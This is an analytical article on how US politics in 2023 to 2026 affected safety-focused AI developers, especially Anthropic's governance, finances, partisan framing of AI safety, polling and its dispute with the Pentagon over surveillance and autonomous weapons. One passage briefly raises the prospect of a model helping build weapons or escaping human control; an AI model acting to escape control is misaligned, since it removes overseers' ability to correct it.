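# How shifts in political climate affect the survival of safety-focused AI developers

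## Safety-focused developers and what they need to survive

A safety-focused developer is a company that builds advanced AI models and publicly makes reducing their dangers part of its purpose, charter or brand. It sells a technology it describes as dangerous, and it usually accepts some limits on how it builds its models or on what customers may do with them. Because those limits can please one government and annoy the next, whether they help or hurt the business depends partly on the political climate, meaning who holds office, what officials and their voters think of AI safety, and how freely officials use their discretion for or against particular firms.

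The definition rests on what a company professes, so a firm can meet it and still build a dangerous model. Google and Meta employ safety researchers too, but neither presents safety as its reason for existing. Even the clearest case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is open to argument. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the filing in which a firm planning to sell shares to the US public discloses its finances and risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, was struck that the warnings extended to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained instead that the company played down the danger, and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as normal as possible. A firm therefore has some choice in how strongly it professes safety, and can tone this down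 for some audiences.

The other two main cases are Safe Superintelligence, a research company with no product on sale as of August 2026, and OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit. Only Anthropic has combined large sales, a safety brand and a public dispute with the US government. Most of the evidence on how politics affects the survival of such firms therefore comes from one company over about two years.

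### How the firms are set up

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated social good as well as profit. Delaware created this type of company in 2013, and Fortune (2025) lists Amalgamated Bank and the online education platform Coursera as other examples. Each company defines its own social good, which can be almost anything. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

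According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board can cite it to justify turning down a lucrative contract on safety grounds, and probably just as well to justify accepting one. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) adds that the duty could lead some investors to discount the stock.

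Because so much depends on who the directors are, Anthropic added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's outside lawyers call it Anthropic's main innovation (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic described the Trust at the outset as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that carries no claim on profits, and it can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

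The S-1 describes a third layer, a single Class F share that Anthropic planned to issue, just before its stock market listing, to a company that the seven founders control. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Ordinary investors who buy the stock therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

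It is less clear how secure the Trust is. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee fits this view.

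These protections guard against a shareholder who wants to end the mission, but they do not bind a government. Officials do not need a board seat to change a firm's policies if they can make those policies burdensome enough that founders, employees or investors want to drop them.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 with an initial funding commitment of $1 billion from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others. According to TIME, its stated aim was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019 the nonprofit launched a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap.

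OpenAI would dispute the judgement that it was a safety-focused developer only in its nonprofit years. It maintains that it remains a nonprofit with the same mission because a foundation still controls the business. After the restructuring, that foundation owned about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The restructuring took 18 months to negotiate, and two state attorneys general took part. OpenAI's charter therefore depends on an agreement with elected officials, which exposes the company to politics in a way that Anthropic's share classes do not.

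Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024, with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and a business model that would insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressures. Hetzner (2024) noted that the founders had not explained how they would pay the bills or reward investors, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI had.

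SSI relies on investors for money and had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had taken a substantial stake a month earlier. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that SSI expected the money to multiply its computing capacity tenfold within 12 months. Because SSI has nothing on sale, it has no customers for a hostile government to frighten away, but it depends more on a few backers, one of which makes the chips it needs.

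### How a developer can fail without losing customers

An ordinary software company with loyal customers is fairly safe, but an AI developer is less so because most of its spending goes on models it has not yet sold. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. The company can't simply stop this spending, because customers seem to notice within months when its models fall behind. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others.

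A developer needs funding while its next model is in training. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the writer Ed Zitron's reporting. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, but its revenue was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion, so it needed outsiders to cover a gap of nearly $21 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, a major shareholder and OpenAI's largest supplier of computing capacity.

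Anthropic was in better shape. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, and its cash on hand at $131 billion. Its weak point is that it has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn reports at least $475 billion in commitments to buy cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The cloud commitments alone equal roughly seven years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic must pay much of the total no matter how little customers use its models, but many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, only about $10.8 billion of future revenue was under contract.

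Anthropic can meet those bills if it keeps growing fast, as it acknowledges in its S-1. A political shock could seriously damage a company in this position by slowing its growth or making investors hesitate for a year, even if it drove no customers away.

Developers need access to computing capacity as well as money. A few firms control most of that capacity, so a developer that can pay for more may still find nobody willing to sell it. Anthropic's largest suppliers are Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Several of these sell competing models, and they also have their own relations with Washington to protect.

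A developer also needs the government to let it release a model, export access to it, and supply federal agencies and their contractors. If officials stop allowing this, customers can't lawfully buy the product even if they still want it.

### Three meanings of survival

When people ask whether a safety-focused developer will survive, they may have any of three things in mind:

- The company stays solvent and independent.
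- It stays among the leading developers.
- It keeps its safety commitments.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, spends $4 billion on serving customers and $9 billion on training new models, and has $6 billion in the bank. It loses $3 billion a year, so its cash will last two years without new investment. If the government turns hostile, the developer could keep every customer and still be unable to raise money because investors are waiting for the dispute to end.

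The firm could cut its training budget to $6 billion. It would then break even and could operate indefinitely, but its models would fall further behind each year, so it would pass the first test and fail the second. Or it could settle its dispute with the government by dropping its usage restrictions, the contract terms that forbid certain uses of its models. Investors would return and training would continue without cuts. The firm would be solvent, independent and at the front of the field, but it would fail the third test. It could also sell itself to a larger company, which might continue the research and keep the restrictions, but the firm would lose its independence. Nolan's account of the S-1 lists nationalization among Anthropic's political risks, and that would also end its independence, even if it were solvent.

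The real firms are harder to grade. Safe Superintelligence is solvent by any ordinary standard, but outsiders can't tell whether it is a leading developer because it has released nothing for them to test. OpenAI plainly passes the second test. On the third, a critic could count the removal of the profit cap as a broken promise, while OpenAI answers that its mission and the foundation's control are intact. Much of that disagreement is about which promises counted as safety commitments. The third test is usable only for specific commitments that outsiders can check, such as a refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons.

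People also differ in which of the three tests they care about. An investor cares mostly about the first two. Someone who supports these firms because they might make AI safer should care about the third, and also about the second if a developer needs to be at the frontier to influence how others behave.

### The routes by which politics reaches a firm

Political hostility or favour can affect a developer in five main ways.

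- Contracts: a government agency can award work to a developer, withhold it, or cancel it.
- Customers: private buyers may delay or demand extra contractual protection when a supplier is in a public fight with the government, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1.
- Regulatory orders: officials can restrict where, when and to whom a company sells a model.
- Capital: investors and lenders can ask for better terms, or wait, if they think a government may damage the business.
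- Policy influence: a company in favour has a say when officials write the rules for its industry, while a company out of favour may find that its rivals have written them.

These routes feed one another. A cancelled contract may be worth little in itself and still make a bank nervous.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its relationship with Anthropic broke down because the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Nolan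 reports, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that it endangers government systems, which bars it from covered federal work. On June 1 Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement for a public share offering. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company made its S-1 public on October 26. In November it raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record for a first sale of shares, and it was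 a listed company at the start of December 2026.

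## How AI safety came to be identified with a party

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, before most voters had a firm view of it. Politicians in Washington were already presenting AI safety as one party's cause, which encourages people to judge it by who supports it. A developer whose brand is safety then risks looking like a political opponent to half the country and, more immediately, to the officials who buy from it and regulate it.

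### How an issue gains a party

Few people have a settled opinion on whether a company should test if its models can help someone make bioweapons before releasing them. On questions like this, voters often adopt the positions of politicians and commentators they already trust. Political scientists call the positions these figures signal "elite cues".

Suppose a Republican voter vaguely likes the idea of testing AI models. If a president she admires calls it a left-wing scheme and her usual news channel repeats this, she has a reason to oppose testing without studying it. A company that lobbied for testing starts to look like part of the other side. People then look for confirmation in the company's donors, the officials it has hired and the people who defend it, and each of these can strengthen that impression.

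Issues don't automatically become identified with a party, and some stay bipartisan for years. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, note that the influence of party cues varies greatly from one context to another.

AI policy did so at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 US state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan:

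- how people define the problem (AI as a civil rights issue attracts different allies from AI as a race with China)
- which remedy they propose, since a study group offends fewer people than a binding rule
- who speaks for it
- which existing policy area it gets attached to, such as policing or labor

Early sponsors kept the support of both parties by relying on academics and avoiding polarized policy areas. This became harder as lobbyists coordinated more and legislators moved from soft measures to stronger ones. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, so the argument relies more on the case studies.

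### What experiments show about party cues and AI

The closest experiment concerns a product, ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with it an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

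Without a warning, the conversation moved people's beliefs by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it moved them by 0.86 points, 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). General trust in AI chatbots also fell, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties. The researchers could make the same company look Republican to Democrats and Democratic to Republicans.

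Political arguments had a different effect when they weren't tied to a party. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It used invented political statements about AI, automation and jobs, none of which named a party. A pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People tended to move away from their starting positions, so opinion became less polarized. Optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition.

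If two studies with such different designs can be compared, they suggest that the party label divides people more than the argument does. But neither team tested whether people who favor safety testing turn against it when they learn that the other party supports it. The nearest evidence on that question comes from vaccines. In the preprint *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), researchers gave Americans misinformation about a novel vaccine and then a correction, which worked only when it came from the reader's own party. If AI is similar, a safety-focused developer under attack from Republicans needs Republican defenders, and praise from Democrats will do little to help it.

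### The US record from 2023 to 2026

Biden's 2023 order addressed civil rights as well as safety. According to Defense One (2024), its safety-test requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defense, and the order also led to guardrails for AI in government benefits and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. Someone who disliked the civil rights provisions therefore had a reason to oppose the whole order, including the safety tests.

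Trump's stated objection was mainly about speech. The Washington Times (2024) reported that at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". The Republican platform of July 2024, which Time quoted, called the order dangerous because it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Only the complaint about innovation clearly applies to the testing requirement, but the platform condemned the whole order, which made the tests a partisan issue too.

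Two governments then removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's Labour government did so first, in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) wrote that the name AI Security Institute "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also wrote that the models themselves could be a source of danger, as well as people misusing them, which is the concern that safety-focused developers were founded to address.

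Fortune (2025) described Kyle's language as close to the Trump administration's, but he announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time, according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. A safety-focused developer can evidently do well with a government that has stopped using the word "safety".

In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CIO Dive, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The center kept the job of evaluating models and finding their vulnerabilities. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed the change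 as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with bipartisan support.

Lutnick and Kyle both distinguished what a chatbot may say about race or politics from whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. "AI safety" had come to cover both, but a politically neutral model can still be dangerous. The label "woke" belongs to the dispute over what chatbots say. DiGiuseppe and Robison trace its use by Trump, who issued an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, and by Elon Musk, who blamed training data. The complaint has some basis, since several studies they cite found a left-wing slant in models' answers on US politics.

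The other concern, that AI will end in catastrophe, does not obviously belong to either party. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who holds it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

The quarrel with Anthropic became public in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder and the company's head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes the response from David Sacks, the venture capitalist then serving as White House AI czar, as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months.

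Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would suit it. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The economic reason behind the accusation was that new companies find it hard to comply with many different state laws.

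Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a prominent Democratic donor, defended Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. If the vaccine result applies here, Amodei chose the better defense, and Hoffman's support may have made the company look more Democratic.

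Four months later, in February 2026, Trump gave Anthropic an explicit party label. During the dispute over military use of Claude, he called it a "Radical Left AI company", as quoted in Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

### Republicans who want rules and Democrats who hesitate

Politicians did not split neatly along party lines over AI regulation. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to pass a provision stopping states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Cobb County Courier). Trump then tried an executive order. He argued for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog, WLF 2026).

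Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, believe that the order Trump signed in December 2025 clarified where the factions stood. Several Republican officials opposed it. Florida governor Ron DeSantis objected to overriding state laws and pushed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. In Utah, the administration told state Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports both episodes. It also quotes Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best.

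The White House also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI bills, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that Republicans in several other states wanted to pass safety bills but feared angering the White House. Party votes on bills that reach the floor therefore understate Republican interest in AI safety, because some bills never get that far.

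Representative Byron Donalds of Florida told NOTUS that he was "not supportive of a blanket moratorium from the federal level". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone further in criticizing the industry. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes blocking state AI laws, tested Hawley's language on voters alongside statements by Pope Leo XIV, Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that voters agreed more strongly with Hawley and the Pope than with Andreessen.

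Democrats were divided too. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined Republican Jay Obernolte in June 2026 in drafting a federal framework that would override state laws. Before the draft appeared, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, had led more than 40 groups in urging her to refuse any such deal.

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position on a proposed ban on state AI laws in late 2025, even though 70% of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose it, according to Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*. Demand Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, had told those voters that Trump and some Republicans were behind the proposal, which probably raised the number. The voters opposed the ban without a cue from Jeffries, but the question gave them a partisan cue by naming the ban's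 Republican supporters.

Some Democrats saw Anthropic's troubles as a chance to win back the technology industry. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia told NOTUS that executives had liked Trump because he promised no regulation, and that Trump had then said, in Beyer's paraphrase, "I'm just gonna take over your whole company". Beyer was defending private property as much as AI safety, but his support could still make Anthropic look more Democratic.

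### What voters of each party think

The party gap in polls about AI ranges from almost none to wide, depending on the question. Pew Research Center found almost no difference in general worry about AI in June 2025. Three other polls found larger gaps. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, asked about the Pentagon dispute. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, that asked about reviewing models. Institute for Family Studies researchers asked about blocking state laws through the annual defense bill.

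| What the pollster asked | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wants other uses | ITIF, February 2026 | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| Support a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute in Star-Telegram, 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
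| AI companies may ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, rather than having to give the military full access | ITIF, February 2026 | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (asked of people aware of the dispute) | ITIF, February 2026 | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Oppose Congress adding a block on state AI laws to the defense bill | Institute for Family Studies, late 2025 | 70% (Harris voters) | 43% (Trump voters) | 27 |

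Different pollsters asked different people, so the order of the rows is only suggestive. But three rows come from a single ITIF survey of 1,976 adults, in which the gap grew as the questions moved from a principle to the military and then to Anthropic. The survey took place on February 25, two days before Trump attacked the company as radical left, so his phrase can't have caused the gap. Trump supported the measure with the widest gap, but even there his voters were opposed by 43% to 25%, with the rest unsure.

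*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes partisan differences on AI regulation as "negligible". That seems too strong, since its own question on reviewing models showed a 12-point gap. Still, the gap is small compared with those on other issues. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens found members of both parties about equally likely to think government had done too little on AI, while the parties differed by 65 to 76 points on most other issues.

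Americans disagree more when pollsters mention China. The Politico poll of September 2026 found them split on whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind China, with Trump's voters caring more about keeping the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority would accept stricter rules even if that meant falling behind, but that Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation.

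Which party voters trust on AI is also unclear. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (Rasmussen Reports, September 2026) gave Democrats a significant advantage. A few weeks later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

Voters have not sorted AI companies the way Trump did. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of highly visible brands, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gaps for Nvidia and Meta also widened. Three months after Trump called Anthropic radical left, its scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point, and it ranked 15th overall, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Much of the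 rest of the industry lost standing with Democrats between 2024 and 2026.

### The administration's turn towards safety measures

The administration had begun to accept some safety measures before autumn 2026. AI Policy Institute (2026) told its survey respondents that by June federal officials were working with major developers so that government experts could test, before release, whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. At the end of September Trump signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

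The officials who had treated regulation as a left-wing project were now asking for some of what safety advocates wanted. Public opinion may have played a part. In the AP-NORC poll, taken shortly before the midterm elections, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control. But Ortutay and Sanders note that Trump still resisted slowing development because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

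There is little evidence up to early December that the change helped safety-branded firms as such, either by giving Anthropic something its rivals did not get or by easing the penalties against it. Anthropic was one of the six companies, but the other five, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had the same deadlines. An appeals court had left the Pentagon's designation in place that September, and Anthropic still listed the dispute among its risks when it published its S-1 a month after the Accord.

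Anthropic may benefit indirectly, because a developer that already pays for safety teams is at less of a disadvantage once its competitors have to pay for them too. But that benefit depends on how strictly the White House holds all six developers to their promises, and the first deadline had not yet passed.

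## Government contracts and the dispute over military use

The most direct way for officials to act against a developer they have turned against is to stop buying from it. The Pentagon stopped being a customer of Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over two of Anthropic's usage restrictions. The contract was tiny compared with the company's revenue, and by autumn civilian agencies were using far more of its software than a year earlier.

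### How a developer wins federal work

A developer first needs approval to handle government data. Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a federal program that vets cloud services at several security levels. The Defense Department grades services by "impact level" and approves classified networks separately. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) lists FedRAMP High, the strictest civilian level, for its government product. Some of Anthropic's models on Amazon's government cloud are also approved at impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified military work.

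A newcomer can use another firm's clearance. The data company Palantir runs a program called FedStart that handles compliance work for other vendors and charges by usage, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. An official must still sign an authorization accepting the remaining risk, and can take a long time to do so or decline.

The agency also needs a contract vehicle, a legal arrangement for placing orders. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, keeps a schedule of approved suppliers and prices. The Pentagon often buys AI through an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract for prototypes outside the main federal procurement rules.

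For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and interviewed some of them. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its traditional contracts, and they preferred deals that were quick, negotiated and easy to revise. But a contract with fewer fixed rules also leaves more of its terms to the government officials who negotiate it.

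A company that wins a federal contract may receive much less than the contract's ceiling, which is the most the agency can pay. The agency has legally committed only the amount it has obligated, and it can usually leave the rest unspent without cancelling the contract. For federal AI contracts as a whole, Brookings gives 2026 figures of $7.2 billion obligated against $91.8 billion in potential awards, or about 8%.

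An administration can also drop a supplier quietly by letting its contract expire, and the supplier would struggle to prove that the reason was political. The Pentagon's public break with Anthropic left much more evidence than an expired contract would have.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump added a test of political neutrality to this process in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma to keep out.

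In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for the White House, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the principles into new contracts and ask vendors for basic documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable use policy. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

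People disagree about what a neutral answer on race or gender looks like, so officials can be strict with one vendor and lenient with another. But the order lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems, and its two principles don't address restrictions on military use. The Pentagon relied on other laws when it acted against Anthropic.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticized "woke AI" as he announced that the military would use xAI's Grok. Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic, according to the encyclopedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. The "woke" complaint was about chatbots' opinions, though Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon was about weapons and surveillance.

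### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each company's contract was worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option, which was not guaranteed (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025).

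The office initially committed 1% of that. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), records obligations of $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the recipient of the xAI award. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI had also started with just under $2 million.

Later payments are hard to trace because other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, as Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Some records appear in other procurement databases. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's agreement, *HQ08832590012*, still showed $2.0 million obligated at the end of March 2026, nine months into the agreement. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic's agreement, *HQ08832590014*, shows the same amount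 but dates from August 2025, so it would miss anything the Pentagon added later. Poulson found that OpenAI earned more from a little-noticed $3.5 million contract to train US Cyber Command staff than the Pentagon had committed under the company's better-known agreement.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under the awards, all four companies agreed to build prototypes, brief officials on where AI was heading, comment on the department's AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

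The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models. This could matter more to a safety-focused developer than the money, because it gave the firm a regular chance to warn the military about the technology. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when reporting on their own products' risks. She would rather rely on independent assessors.

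### The dispute in order

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. It had supported the armed forces since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It accepted all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

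The company gave a different reason for each exception. It regarded mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and likely to endanger soldiers as well as civilians, so this objection was practical and, in principle, temporary.

The talks broke down over amendments to the 2025 agreement. The Pentagon wanted a follow-up deal for classified networks, and Anthropic refused to sign unless the contract itself ruled out the two uses. By mid-February 2026, officials were pressing four leading developers to allow military use for "all lawful purposes" and were considering cutting Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

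The dispute had worsened after a raid in Venezuela in which the military used Claude. A senior Anthropic official reportedly asked a Palantir executive about it afterwards, and the executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied this account, telling Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and that its talks with industry partners had been routine and technical.

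On February 26 Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a public post. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reports that the post infuriated defense officials, who thought he was playing to his own staff and to engineers at rival companies. They feared the post would make other AI firms harder to work with and felt he could have walked away more quietly.

The next day, February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. Taken literally, that would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on. Anthropic replied that, by law, the designation could apply only to the use of Claude in contract work for the department.

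Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4, and the Pentagon confirmed it publicly a day later. Amodei said the notice covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their military contracts, a much narrower scope than Hegseth had announced. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Trump had given the military six months to phase Claude out. The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which had just begun.

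OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours of the February announcement. Its amended contract provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combat commands. OpenAI maintains that the agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that its terms were safer than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. But it soon had to amend the terms, and Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

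If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI much like those it had punished another company for requesting. It may have accepted them because the wording let officials make the final decision, or because it trusted OpenAI more. The released papers don't resolve this, since the government redacted the whole section on oversight of the system. Two other documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to make its model refuse less often, though both sides call them drafts and say the final contract has no such term.

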